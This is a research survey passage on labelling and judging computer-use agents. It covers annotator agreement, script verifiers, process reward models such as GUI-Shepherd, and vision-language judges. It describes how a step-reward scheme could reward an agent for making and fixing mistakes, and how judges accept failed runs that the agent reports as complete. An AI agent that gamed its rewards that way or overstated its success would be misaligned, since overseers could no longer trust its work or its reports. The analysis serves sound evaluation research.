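Studies that measure step agreement should report more than a percentage, because incorrect steps are rare. In CUAStepBench, about 9% of steps are incorrect. Suppose two annotators each mark 9 of 100 steps as incorrect and agree on 90 of the 100. Only 4 steps are marked incorrect by both, and kappa is 0.39. Each annotator marked 5 of their 9 incorrect steps where the other marked the step correct.

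### Why people get it wrong

Sometimes the screenshots don't show whether the agent succeeded. *CUARewardBench* describes a task to compress an image to under 600 KB in GIMP, an image editor, where nothing on the screen shows the size of the finished file. In the spreadsheet run, the screen may look much the same before and after Ctrl+S, so an annotator may have to assume that the save worked. Lù and colleagues let their experts open the website when the screenshots weren't enough, but that is often impossible with old recordings.

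Even when a long run contains evidence of a failure, it may be hard to find. Rosset and colleagues note that a failure may show up in only one screenshot deep inside a run. An error can also happen well before it becomes visible. In Zhao and colleagues' data, half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, but it took until about step 16 for half of them to show any outward sign of failure. To label the right step, an annotator has to notice that sign and then work back to the cause. Failed runs in OSReward are also markedly longer than successful ones, so annotators have more to read in the runs where they have the most to find.

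Annotators may not know the software well enough to recognise a mistake. In another CUARewardBench example, the user asks for larger text on an Ubuntu desktop, and the agent magnifies the whole screen instead. A model judge accepted this because it lacked the knowledge that Ubuntu has a separate setting for text size, and a person unfamiliar with Ubuntu could easily make the same mistake.

Other disagreements come from ambiguous instructions. For example, an agent might book a restaurant table through OpenTable when the user asked for Resy. Rosset and colleagues tell annotators to assume that the user mainly wants the table and would accept another site, but another reasonable person could treat the site as a requirement. Sun and colleagues tried to remove such cases in advance by having annotators check each other's instructions for ambiguity and other faults, and kept only about 800 of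 1,500 drafts.

The most troublesome runs are probably those that look successful. One of Rosset and colleagues' annotators described several. In one, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche that met a list of conditions. It set the right filters and sorted by price, but chose a car when a cheaper one was visible in the results. In another, it found the list of maps the user wanted but never passed it on. Both runs were methodical until the last step, which made them harder to reject than sloppy-looking failures, and the annotator at first gave both too much credit. The annotator also admitted to "filling in gaps with 'likely true' background knowledge" when the agent's claims sounded plausible.

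### Are scripts more reliable?

A rule-based verifier isn't affected by fatigue or by how confident the agent sounds, and it can detect a failed save even when the screen shows no warning. But whoever writes the verifier has to foresee every acceptable result.

Lù and colleagues compared the results of their five benchmarks' official scripts with the experts' verdicts. The experts agreed with 83.8% of the scripts' passes, but the scripts passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful.

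In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that scripts had scored as failures. They concluded that 23 of these verdicts were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases the agent had done the task, and in the other 7 the task was impossible or something outside the agent's control had blocked it.

| Benchmark | What the script checks | Runs audited | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks |
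|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the desktop | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answers and page state on self-hosted websites | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, for tasks that need images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in ServiceNow, an office workflow system | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answers found on the live web | 23 | 0 | 5 |

The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks, but the pattern makes sense. Scripts did best in WorkArena, where the result is a structured record with known fields. In AssistantBench, agents encountered broken search engines and CAPTCHAs. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

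The two studies report different rates of scripts rejecting good work because they divide by different totals. Lù and colleagues divide by all the runs that experts judged successful, while Dong and colleagues divide by all the runs that scripts rejected. If experts would pass 25 of 100 runs, then at the rates Lù and colleagues found, the scripts would pass 14 of those 25 and reject 11. They would reject about 83 runs in total, so about 13% of their rejections would be wrong, which is close to the 10.7% in Dong and colleagues' audit. The scripts reject nearly half of the successful runs, but most of their rejections are still right because most runs fail. Dong and colleagues looked only at rejected runs, so their audit doesn't measure how often scripts pass bad work.

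Wan and colleagues compared scripts with a model judge, OpenAI's Codex agent, on about 1,000 runs. The scripts and the model disagreed on 71. A person rechecked those without knowing which verdict was the model's, and sided with the model on 48 and with the script on 23. If the person was right each time, the scripts were wrong on at least about 5% of all the runs and the model on at least about 2%. Both may also have been wrong on some of the runs where they agreed, which nobody rechecked. The comparison may also favour the model somewhat. If the person and the model both judged from the recorded screens, they could miss the same hidden fact about a file and reject a correct script verdict.

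People are better than scripts at recognising unexpected but valid solutions, but worse at checking exact states that the screen doesn't show. A second annotator can also catch some of the first one's slips, whereas a script makes the same mistake every time it runs.

### Does a model's help bias the labels?

Models now draft labels for annotators, flag labels that look wrong and provide second assessments. This help can remove mistakes, but it can also bias human labels toward the model's output.

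CUAVerifierBench provides the most direct evidence, because its annotators judged each run twice, first blind and then after seeing the verdict and reasoning of an automatic verifier built by Rosset and colleagues. On the second pass, they changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly always from success to failure.

Much of this was probably real correction. The screenshots showed the cheaper Porsche, so annotators could check it themselves. After the second look, they still accepted many runs that the verifier had marked as failures. But the experiment can't separate correction from deference, because it included no deliberately false verdicts to test whether annotators would accept those too.

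The second look also didn't clearly make the annotators more consistent. Their disagreements about the outcome fell from 22 to 18, which Rosset and colleagues describe as a slight improvement, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell from 0.57 to 0.53. Passes had become rarer, and the published figures imply that chance agreement rose from about 52% to 64%. The verifier led both annotators to record more failures, but it didn't bring them closer together than that shift alone would explain.

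An audit has a subtler bias, since it finds only the mistakes that the auditing model flags. For CUAStepBench, one annotator checked every label twice, and then Codex flagged 51. Two annotators reviewed these, corrected 12 and dropped 7 runs they couldn't agree on. They left the other 32 unchanged, so they weren't simply deferring to Codex. But if the first annotator and Codex had made the same mistake, the audit would have missed it. Wan and colleagues also score Codex as a judge on the finished benchmark. Correcting labels that Codex flagged will tend to raise its score, by up to 4.3 points if all 12 corrections moved toward its verdict.

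Drafts are the riskiest of the three because the annotator never forms an independent view. Zhao and colleagues could hardly have covered 63,000 steps without them, and two people did review each failed run in full. A cheap safeguard would be to have people label a random sample without the draft and compare the results. Having annotators record a label before they see the model's, as Rosset and colleagues did, serves the same purpose and shows how much the model changed each annotator's judgment.

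### What "ground truth" means here

Some disagreements over labels have no single right answer, even though researchers usually call the final human label the ground truth. If an agent correctly answers a question from memory, a script that compares answers will pass it, while Sun and colleagues' annotators must fail it for not checking the answer. Both have applied their rule correctly, so retraining the annotators or repairing the script wouldn't remove the disagreement. To resolve it, somebody has to decide what the agent is supposed to do.

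Other disagreements have a right answer, and whether the final label is correct depends on the process that produced it. In Dong and colleagues' audit, two groups of people, working blind, reviewed 104 of the 150 runs, including every run on which two model judges had disagreed. The groups agreed on 85.6% of the runs they reviewed, with a kappa of 0.59, but one group found 20.2% of the scripts' verdicts wrong and the other 13.5%. A majority vote settled the runs on which the groups differed. The verdicts on the remaining 46 runs were based only on the two models agreeing. The headline figure of 15.3% therefore depends on who did the judging as well as on the sample.

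Dong and colleagues also kept an "unclear" category, which they used for 5 runs. Sun and colleagues and Wan and colleagues both dropped some of their unclear runs. Dropping them gives cleaner labels for testing a judge but makes judging look easier than it is, because a deployed agent will keep producing runs whose outcome nobody can determine from the recording.

The correction rates for OSReward's hard cases and CUAStepBench are both between 4% and 5%, on runs that people had already checked more than once. These rates give a rough idea of how much error remains after careful labelling. Further mistakes may remain, so if one automatic judge leads another by two or three points on such difficult runs, the difference could come from errors in the labels.

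## How is a process reward model built from human step labels?

For GUI-Shepherd, released in September 2025, Chen and colleagues collected human labels for 52,000 steps and trained a process reward model on them. They used the model to reward an agent during training and to check an agent's actions before execution. They also tested whether better labels lead to a better agent.

### From labels to a model

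Half of the labelled steps come from complete runs on Android emulators. The runs use tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks with scripts that check for success. They include the screens an agent reaches late in a long task but cover few apps. The other half start from single screens in AndroidControl, a more varied collection of recorded phone tasks.

The final set has equal numbers of positive and negative labels, but mistakes are usually rarer in ordinary runs. In CUAStepBench, they make up about 9% of steps. A model score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that an action has an even chance of being right in normal use.

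An in-house team labelled the steps, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote an explanation for each label. Under GPT-4o's instructions, sensible exploration, dismissing a pop-up and undoing an earlier mistake all count as correct, while a step that leads nowhere or ignores a much more direct path is incorrect. The instructions also include the expected correct action, but GPT-4o has to write as if it hadn't seen that action. Qin and colleagues' objection to reasoning written with the answer in view applies here too.

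The reward model starts out as a copy of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the same 7-billion-parameter agent that it will later supervise. Given an instruction q, a screenshot oₜ and an action aₜ, it writes an explanation and then "True" or "False". Each of those words is a single token, the unit of text that a language model produces at one time, so the model needs no new parts. It gives the two tokens raw scores, called logits, which convert into a probability:

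P(True) = e^ℓ(True) / (e^ℓ(True) + e^ℓ(False))

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

loss = −log P(y | q, oₜ, aₜ)

where y is the label that the person gave. Suppose the model sees the agent about to type the short range and gives "True" a logit of 2 and "False" a logit of 1. Then P(True) is 0.73. If the annotator marked the step as negative, the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31, and training pushes the probability of "True" down. If the annotator overlooked the missing row and marked the step as positive, the loss is only 0.31, and training makes the model slightly more confident in the mistake.

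The model's input doesn't include anything that happens after the action. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, object that an action's value may become clear only from later actions, and they score steps in groups after the run ends. That helps in training, but a model that needs the later steps can't check an action before the agent takes it.

### Rewarding every step

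To train the agent, Chen and colleagues use PPO. In each round, the agent attempts eight tasks on eight emulators, with at most 15 steps per task. Each step then earns the reward

rₜ = w₁ĉₜ + w₂fₜ

where ĉₜ is the process reward model's verdict, fₜ depends on whether the harness can read the action, and w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights. No term in the formula depends on whether the agent completed the task.

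PPO needs an advantage for each step. When every step earns a reward, the value model V(xₜ) predicts the total reward still to come. Chen and colleagues turn these predictions into advantages with generalized advantage estimation, a method from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts with how much each step changed the outlook:

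δₜ = rₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ)

This is positive if the step's reward, plus what the value model expects afterwards, exceeds what it expected before. The advantage then adds in the later changes, with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Both γ and λ lie between 0 and 1. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and λ sets how much credit or blame earlier steps get when later results are better or worse than expected.

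A three-step version of the spreadsheet task shows how this works. The file is already open, and the agent clicks B12, types a formula and saves. It types the short range in half of its runs and never repairs it. The process reward model gives the click 1 every time, and gives the formula and the save 1 if the range is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected total reward is therefore 2 before the click and 1 before the formula. Before the save, it should be 1 after the full range and 0 after the short one. But suppose the value model can't yet tell the two formulas apart, so it predicts the average, 0.5. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.5, a run with the short range gives:

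| Step | Reward | V before | V after | δ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click B12 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.375 |
| Type the short range | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| Save | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The calculation works backward from the last step. The save gets −0.5, the formula gets −0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75, and the click gets 0 + 0.5 × (−0.75) = −0.375. The formula, where the mistake was made, gets the lowest value. The click gets a negative value even though it wasn't a mistake, but it gets +0.375 in runs with the full range, so the two values cancel out over time.

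If the agent received only an outcome reward, all three rewards in this run would be 0, and the same uninformative value model would predict 0.5 throughout. The advantages would be −0.125 for the click, −0.25 for the formula and −0.5 for the save. Training would mostly discourage saving the file, at least until enough successful runs cancelled out this effect.

Once the value model can detect the short range, the advantages follow the same pattern with both kinds of reward. They are −0.5, −1 and 0 with step rewards, and half that size with an outcome reward (−0.25, −0.5 and 0). So in this example step rewards help only while the value model is poor. Chen and colleagues also improve the value model directly, by starting it from the process reward model's weights.

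The choice of λ matters for the same reason. With λ = 0, each advantage is just that step's δ, which has little noise but includes any error in the value model. In the outcome-reward run above, the short range would get no blame. With λ = 1, the advantage uses all the rewards the agent went on to receive, so errors in the value model don't bias it, but it varies much more from run to run. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the worse problem, because more runs average out noise, while bias can lead to a poor policy however many runs there are.

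The discount also creates bias, which matters more for long tasks. Even with γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps later counts for only about 5% of its value. The bias hardly affects runs of 15 steps, but it would affect the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

Another drawback of step rewards is that they add up, so a longer run with a mistake can outscore a shorter flawless one. If a correct step scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the original six-step spreadsheet run scores 5, while a flawless four-step run scores only 4. With discounting at γ = 0.9, the totals are 3.9 and 3.4, so the longer run still scores higher. An agent that maximised this total would have an incentive to make mistakes and repair them. The 15-step cap limits how much it could gain this way, and a large enough bonus for finishing the task would remove the incentive.

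### Choosing among candidate actions

A process reward model can also check actions while the agent works, without any further training of the agent. At each step:

1. The agent proposes several actions for the current screen.
2. The reward model scores each one by its logit for "True".
3. The harness executes the action with the highest score and takes the next screenshot.

Before step 3 of the spreadsheet run, the candidates might be the full range, the short range and the AutoSum button. All three might be judged True, so ranking them requires the logits. As He and colleagues point out, the agent learns nothing from these choices, so it needs the reward model at every step for as long as the agent is in use.

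Chen and colleagues tested GUI-Shepherd on complete tasks and on single steps from AndroidControl. For the single steps, a test script compares the agent's action with the recorded one. The agent alone picked the right type of action, such as a click or a scroll, 77.4% of the time. This rose to 81.1% when GUI-Shepherd chose among three candidates and to 81.7% with five, but increasing the number to as many as 16 brought no further gain.

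The agent achieved 3.4 points of that 3.7-point improvement without the human labels, reaching 80.8% when it ranked its own three candidates by its own probabilities. These figures don't support Chen and colleagues' description of the gain from self-ranking as minor and the gain from GUI-Shepherd as substantially larger. They compared the two only on single steps, so the human labels could still matter more in long runs, where the agent may be confidently wrong. GPT-4o's explanations also added little here, since a version of GUI-Shepherd trained on the labels alone reached 80.9%.

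GUI-Shepherd's verdicts also worked well as a substitute for recorded actions in another test on AndroidControl. Chen and colleagues trained the agent with GRPO, using one or the other as the reward. The verdicts produced about 85% of the improvement in action type that the recorded actions did, but took 375 training steps instead of 200.

### Results on complete tasks

The main test is AndroidWorld, where the agent must finish whole tasks. It has 116 tasks, so each one counts for about 0.9 percentage points of the score.

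| Agent | Success rate | Tasks solved (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B as released | 32.8% | 38 |
| With GUI-Shepherd as checker, three candidates | 37.9% | 44 |
| Trained by PPO with outcome rewards | 37.0% | 43 |
| Trained by GRPO with outcome rewards | 37.0% | 43 |
| Trained by PPO with GUI-Shepherd's step rewards | 40.5% | 47 |

The outcome rewards came from the benchmark's success scripts, so they contained no reward-model error. The agent with step rewards still did better, even though its reward never included the result the benchmark measures. Chen and colleagues conclude that dense rewards from a reliable process reward model are better than outcome rewards.

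The evidence for that is thin, because the gap between 40.5% and 37.0% is about four tasks. Each success rate has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and the difference between two independent rates of this size has a standard error of about 6.4 points. Both agents attempted the same tasks, which can make the comparison more precise. But even if the agent with step rewards solved every task the other did plus four more, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight. This calculation also leaves out variation between training runs, because repeating a run with a different random seed can change the agent's success rate.

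The nine-task gain over the original agent is more convincing, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would do on unfamiliar apps, because half of the step labels come from AndroidWorld and the agent also practised there. The comparison with outcome rewards is also slightly uneven, since one agent benefited from 26,000 human labels on AndroidWorld runs and the other had only the scripts. If only the first agent's value model started from GUI-Shepherd's weights, part of the gap could come from that.

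Chen and colleagues also had to rewrite AndroidWorld's connection to the emulators and all its success scripts, because the original version didn't work on their computing cluster. Their score for the original agent matched one that other developers obtained, but comparisons within their own set-up are still safer than comparisons with scores from elsewhere.

Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) got mixed results on the same benchmark in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, using step rewards from a model's own scoring. Their 7-billion-parameter agent reached 39.7% with outcome rewards and 36.2% with step rewards, and the 3-billion-parameter agent reached 26.7% and 27.5%, respectively. The larger agent's gap is four tasks, the same size as the gap Chen and colleagues found but in the opposite direction.

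### How much label quality matters

Human labels are expensive, so Chen and colleagues tested what they would lose by using GPT-4o's labels instead. They collected labels from people and from GPT-4o with two prompts, and had experts check 100 labels from each source. They then trained a reward model on each set of labels and used each model as a checker on AndroidWorld.

| Source of labels | Labels correct | Reward model accuracy | Agent success | Tasks solved (approx.) |
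|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | – | – | 32.8% | 38 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 86% | 86.3% | 33.6% | 39 |
| GPT-4o, improved prompt | 92% | 89.7% | 34.4% | 40 |
| People | 98% | 94.9% | 36.2% | 42 |

The order is the same in every column, which is consistent with better labels making better reward models and better reward models making better agents. The link between labels and reward models is fairly well supported, since the reward models' accuracy on a separate test set differs by up to 8.6 points. No reward model was clearly more accurate than the labels it was trained on, so training didn't average out the labelling errors.

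The second link is weaker, because the three agents differ by only one to three tasks, and scores vary by about that much between Chen and colleagues' experiments. With a checker based on human labels, the agent solved about 42 tasks in this experiment and about 44 in the main one. That difference is as large as the gap in tasks solved between human labels and GPT-4o's better labels.

The label accuracies are also rough estimates. With 100 samples, the 95% confidence intervals are about 93% to 99% for people, 85% to 96% for GPT-4o with the improved prompt and 78% to 92% for GPT-4o with the basic one. GPT-4o was probably less accurate than people with the basic prompt, but this is less certain with the improved one. The 98% for people is higher than the 79% to 89% agreement found on whole runs. Single steps may be easier to judge, and discarding the items that annotators marked "unsure" probably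 raised the figure.

The experiment tested the model only as a checker. Label errors could do more damage when the model supplies the training reward, because the agent can learn to repeat whatever the model wrongly accepts. GPT-4o is also an old model, so its error rate is weak evidence of how well current models would label the same steps.

### Building a checker with fewer labels

Three other projects tried to avoid most of this labelling. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) built a process reward model for web agents from right actions that people demonstrated and wrong ones that models supplied. *OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used rules to insert errors into existing recordings. *GUI-PRA* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave a general model some written principles and tools for inspecting the screen instead of training a reward model.

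| System | Human work | Work by models or rules |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Shepherd | 52,000 step labels | Explanations |
| Web-Shepherd | 851 demonstrated tasks with 9,473 actions, and a success script for each task | 30,960 wrong actions, checklists |
| OS-Oracle | 738 step labels, for testing only | About 151,000 wrong actions, explanations |
| GUI-PRA | No step labels | 64 principles drawn from 100 runs |

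To build Web-Shepherd, Kim and colleagues trained annotators for three hours and had them demonstrate tasks on 50 websites. Project managers reviewed the demonstrations and discarded 15%. For each action in a demonstration, models proposed five alternatives, and rules removed those that might also be valid, such as typing straight into a search box instead of clicking it first. The remaining alternatives counted as wrong, although no person had judged them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can miss valid alternatives, in which case the reward model learns to penalize valid actions that differ from the annotator's.

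Web-Shepherd first turns the instruction into a checklist of subgoals. For each proposed action, it writes feedback and then marks every item "Yes", "No" or "In Progress". With L items on the list, the score is

r = (1/L) Σₗ [Pₗ(Yes) + 0.5 · Pₗ(In Progress)]

and the system averages this over several sampled evaluations. A checklist for the spreadsheet task might be to open the file, enter the total and save. When the agent proposes a formula, the three items might have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 for "Yes" and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 for "In Progress". The items then score 0.95, 0.75 and 0.1, and the action scores 0.6. The short range could score almost as well as the full one, because both look like entering a total. A checklist measures progress well, but it detects this kind of mistake only if the model also checks the details.

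Kim and colleagues tested Web-Shepherd on WebArena-lite, which has 165 web tasks. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, solved 23.6% of them alone and 34.5% when Web-Shepherd chose among five candidate actions. The gain was 18 tasks, a little over twice the standard error. When GPT-4o-mini chose among the candidates itself, using a checklist, it solved only one more task than it did alone, so Web-Shepherd's training was important. Kim and colleagues left using Web-Shepherd as a reward in reinforcement learning for later work because of the computation it requires.

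**OS-Oracle.** Wu and colleagues started from seven existing datasets, including the desktop demonstrations that Wang and colleagues collected. These contain mostly correct steps, so a reward model trained on them alone would have almost no mistakes to learn from. Wu and colleagues wrote rules that create four kinds of error:

- **Failed operations:** typing before clicking on the text field, repeating a click that already worked, or scrolling when the page can't move any further.
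- **Poor recovery:** carrying on from an unexpected screen instead of going back.
- **Bad timing at the end:** stopping before the task is done, or continuing after it is.
- **Wrong location:** clicking on the wrong element.

GPT-4o wrote the explanations, knowing which error each example contained. Wu and colleagues compared these artificial errors with mistakes GPT-4o had identified in the usual way. With 50,000 correct and 50,000 incorrect steps in each case, training on the artificial errors raised the model's accuracy on their human-labelled test from 58.3% to 60.0%, while training on GPT-4o's labels lowered it to 55.4%. Labels that are wrong too often can therefore be worse than no labels. But rules like these produce fairly obvious errors, and none of the four kinds would teach the model to notice a formula that misses one row.

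The finished model got 68.0% of the test items right, about the same as GPT-5, on a test where guessing would get 50%. GUI-Shepherd's 94.9% comes from a different test with its own labels, so the two figures aren't comparable. When Wu and colleagues' model rejects an action, the agent has to propose another, up to three times. On OSWorld, this raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B's score from 29.2% to 31.0%, or about seven more tasks out of 369.

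In GUI-PRA, Xiong and colleagues argue that a reward model often fails because it lacks criteria for judging steps or can't see important details in a full screenshot. To supply the criteria, they had GPT-5.1 compare 50 successful and 50 failed runs and write general principles, for example that a form should be submitted only after all the required fields are filled in. To help the reward model see details, they let it list the elements on the screen, locate a particular one, or zoom in on a region. In the spreadsheet task, it could enlarge the formula bar and compare the formula's range with the rows of the table before accepting the formula.

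An agent based on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B solved 47.6% of AndroidWorld tasks alone. It solved 49.6% when the same model chose among eight candidates after a single look at the screen, and 54.7% when the model chose using the principles and tools, a further gain of about six tasks. Sampling each single-look score three times didn't help, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. But giving the principles and tools to the agent itself cut its success rate to 32.8%, which suggests that acting and checking work better as separate jobs.

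Choosing among candidates can help only if the agent proposes a good one. When Xiong and colleagues ran the agent eight times on every task, at least one run succeeded on 56.0% of tasks. Choosing at every step could exceed that rate by combining good actions that no single run contained, but GUI-PRA had already come close to it. Across the eight runs, the agent completed only five of the benchmark's hard tasks, and GUI-PRA did not improve the success rate on hard tasks.

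Inspection also raised the time for each decision from 11.6 to 18.3 seconds, and it depends on tools that can be wrong without any sign of trouble. In one task, the tool for locating elements kept mistaking the Google Lens shortcut for the Camera app, and the agent went back and forth between Lens and the home screen until it failed.

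## Can vision-language models replace the annotators?

A vision-language model can do an annotator's job by reading a finished run and judging whether it succeeded, or by labeling every step. On ordinary runs, the best models now judge success about as accurately as one careful person. Cheaper models mark many failed runs as successful. When labeling every step, no model tested so far finds half of the errors without flagging more correct steps than errors.

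### Precision, recall and what training needs

A judge accepts some runs as successes and rejects the rest. Four numbers describe how well it does:

- **Precision:** the share of accepted runs that really succeeded.
- **Negative predictive value (NPV):** the share of rejected runs that really failed.
- **Recall:** the share of real successes that the judge accepts.
- **Specificity:** the share of real failures that the judge rejects.

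Filtered behaviour cloning copies only the accepted runs, so precision matters most. Low recall wastes good runs, but developers can generate more. Reinforcement learning also learns from the rejected runs, and a wrongly rejected success teaches the agent to avoid actions that worked, so it needs a high NPV as well. In *CUARewardBench*, the Youtu-Agent Team prioritises precision and NPV for both uses, reasoning that more sampling can make up for lost data but not for wrong rewards.

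Precision and NPV have a drawback, which is that they change with the agent's success rate even when the judge behaves exactly as before. Recall and specificity don't depend on that rate directly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, combines the two error rates into one number for methods like GRPO. A successful run earns an average reward equal to the recall, and a failed run earns 1 − specificity. Subtracting the group average removes whatever both kinds of run earn alike, which leaves

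J = recall + specificity − 1

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts successful and failed runs equally often. If the judge's errors are random within each of these two groups, J measures how much of the real difference between success and failure remains in the reward. It doesn't give the final size of the update, because GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

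### Verdicts on whole runs

Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as judges on the 1,019 human-labelled runs in OSReward. Each model received the instruction, the text of all the agent's reasoning and actions, and the last five screenshots. It had no tools and couldn't open the files the agent had worked on. These six results show the range:

| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy on hard subset |
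|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0% | 96.6% | 79.8% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 31.1% |

The top two are too close to rank on a test of this size. The list also predates the strongest agents of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, which may judge better.

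Pairs of OSReward's annotators agreed 83.3% of the time. This implies that each was right on about 91% of runs if their errors were independent, and on fewer if they tended to make the same mistakes. The best judges are therefore close to a single annotator in accuracy.

The hard subset has 284 runs, about 70% of them failures. On average, the judges classified 52% of the runs correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7%, no higher than a judge that rejected every run, but it caught 70% of the failures and accepted 70% of the successes. These scores are less bad than they look, because most of the subset comes from runs on which the three annotators had split two to one. At most two of the three can be right about such a run, so the annotators' average accuracy on the split runs can't exceed 67%. A single judgment isn't enough for these runs, whether it comes from a person or a good model.

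Results on CUAStepBench, which also consists of difficult runs, are similar. Wan and colleagues recruited a blind expert, who matched 80.9% of the final verdicts. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, matched about 79%, a figure inferred from its published precision and recall. Codex was stricter than the expert, with a recall of 70.3% against 84.1%. It also helped audit the labels, which may have raised its score.

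Wan and colleagues rank judges by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 for whole runs favors lenient judges. About 145 of the 278 runs succeeded, so a judge that accepted every run would score 68.6%. CUAJudge, which checks screenshots against a list of key points, scores 68.5% with GPT-5-mini, while the researchers' own SeekJudge-9B scores 74.2%. But the published figures imply that both judge about 71% of runs correctly. SeekJudge-9B has a higher F1 because it accepts more runs, both successful and failed.

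### Leniency towards false successes

Most judges tend to accept false successes, which are failed runs that look finished, often because the agent reports them as complete. Sun and colleagues report that wrongful acceptances outnumbered wrongful rejections three to one across judges, and about two to one for the strongest. But the recall and specificity they publish for all 27 judges imply a pooled ratio above four to one.

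They also describe accepting an incomplete task as the leading error of every judge. Such leniency is common, but their own results contradict the claim for GPT-5.2, which wrongly rejected about 119 successes and wrongly accepted about 45 failures.

In one of their examples, which is close to the spreadsheet task, an agent enters a plausible formula in LibreOffice Calc and saves the file, but the formula returns zero when the source data clearly isn't zero. In another, the user asks for the output of a "git status" command. The output never appears in the terminal, but the agent's account of the run persuades judges that the task is done.

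To find out what the judges were relying on, Sun and colleagues changed one part of the input at a time:

| Change | Verdicts that flipped | Average effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all the agent's reasoning and actions | 22.7% | −7.2 points |
| Remove the reasoning but keep the actions | 11.6% | −1.8 points |
| Show different screenshots or remove the click marker | 5–7% | Under half a point |
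| Run the same judge again with random sampling | 6–9% | Little change |

Changing the visual input made no more difference than running the judge again. The text had a much larger effect, and a judge that relies on the agent's own account is easy to mislead with a confident closing claim. But deleting the text lowers accuracy. It also removes a record of what the agent typed and did early in the run, which the last five screenshots may not show. None of the visual changes removed every screenshot, so the experiment doesn't show that judges could do without them.

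A judge trained for the purpose can work without the text. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model that receives only the instruction and a video with one frame per step. To fit long runs into memory, they dropped image patches that were part of a plain background or hadn't changed since an earlier frame. On their own test, the model reached 84.7% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.2. However, many of the failure examples in its training data are successful demonstrations paired with the wrong instruction, which may be easier to spot than an agent's near miss.

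Judges become even more lenient on long runs. When Sun and colleagues compared eight judges with OSWorld's scripts, agreement fell from 76% to 57% once a run passed 16 steps, and the share of failures the judges accepted rose from 20% to 37%. Five final screenshots can't confirm everything a long task required. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the scripts, which often reject good work. But leading agents now take hundreds of steps on OSWorld 2.0, far more than this test covered.

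Besides trusting the agent too readily, vision-language models can also reason badly or misread the screen. The Youtu-Agent Team examined 53 wrong verdicts by GLM-4.5V, the best open model in *CUARewardBench*. It attributed 19 to faulty reasoning, 16 to misreading the screen, 9 to misunderstanding an action and 8 to missing knowledge of the software. The screenshots lacked the necessary evidence in only one case. In one of the misread runs, the agent had struck through all but the last few characters of a line of text. In one of the reasoning errors, the model first recognised that the agent had set the decimal separator correctly, but then reasoned its way to the wrong verdict.

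Judges are weaker still at grading how a successful run went. On OSReward's alignment grade, which covers unrequested side effects, the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 58.7%, while always giving the same grade would score 50%. Developers who accept runs with side effects and use a separate grade to penalise the damage can't yet leave that grade to a model.

### When most runs fail

A judge's leniency costs more when the agent is weak, because there are more failures to accept. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and succeeds on 200. The table applies the recall and specificity of two OSReward judges to those runs:

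| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 182 of 200 | Nearly all 200 |
| Failures accepted | 89 of 800 | 430 of 800 |
| Precision | 67% | 32% |
| NPV | 98% | 99.9% |
| J | 0.80 | 0.46 |

About a third of the runs that the better judge accepts are failures. For the weaker judge, the share is about two thirds, so filtered behaviour cloning with that judge would mostly copy failed runs. Both shares are higher than on the benchmark itself, where 43% of runs succeed and the judges have precisions of 86% and 59%, meaning that 14% and 41% of the runs they accept are failures.

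For a strong agent, the judge's rejections become less reliable than its approvals. If the agent succeeds on 900 of 1,000 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8's rates would give a precision of 99%. But the judge would reject 80 good runs along with 89 bad ones, so nearly half of its rejections would be wrong. Reinforcement learning on tasks that the agent has almost mastered would then penalize many good runs. The rates themselves would probably change too, since a strong agent's remaining failures are likely to be subtler.

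### Labels on single steps

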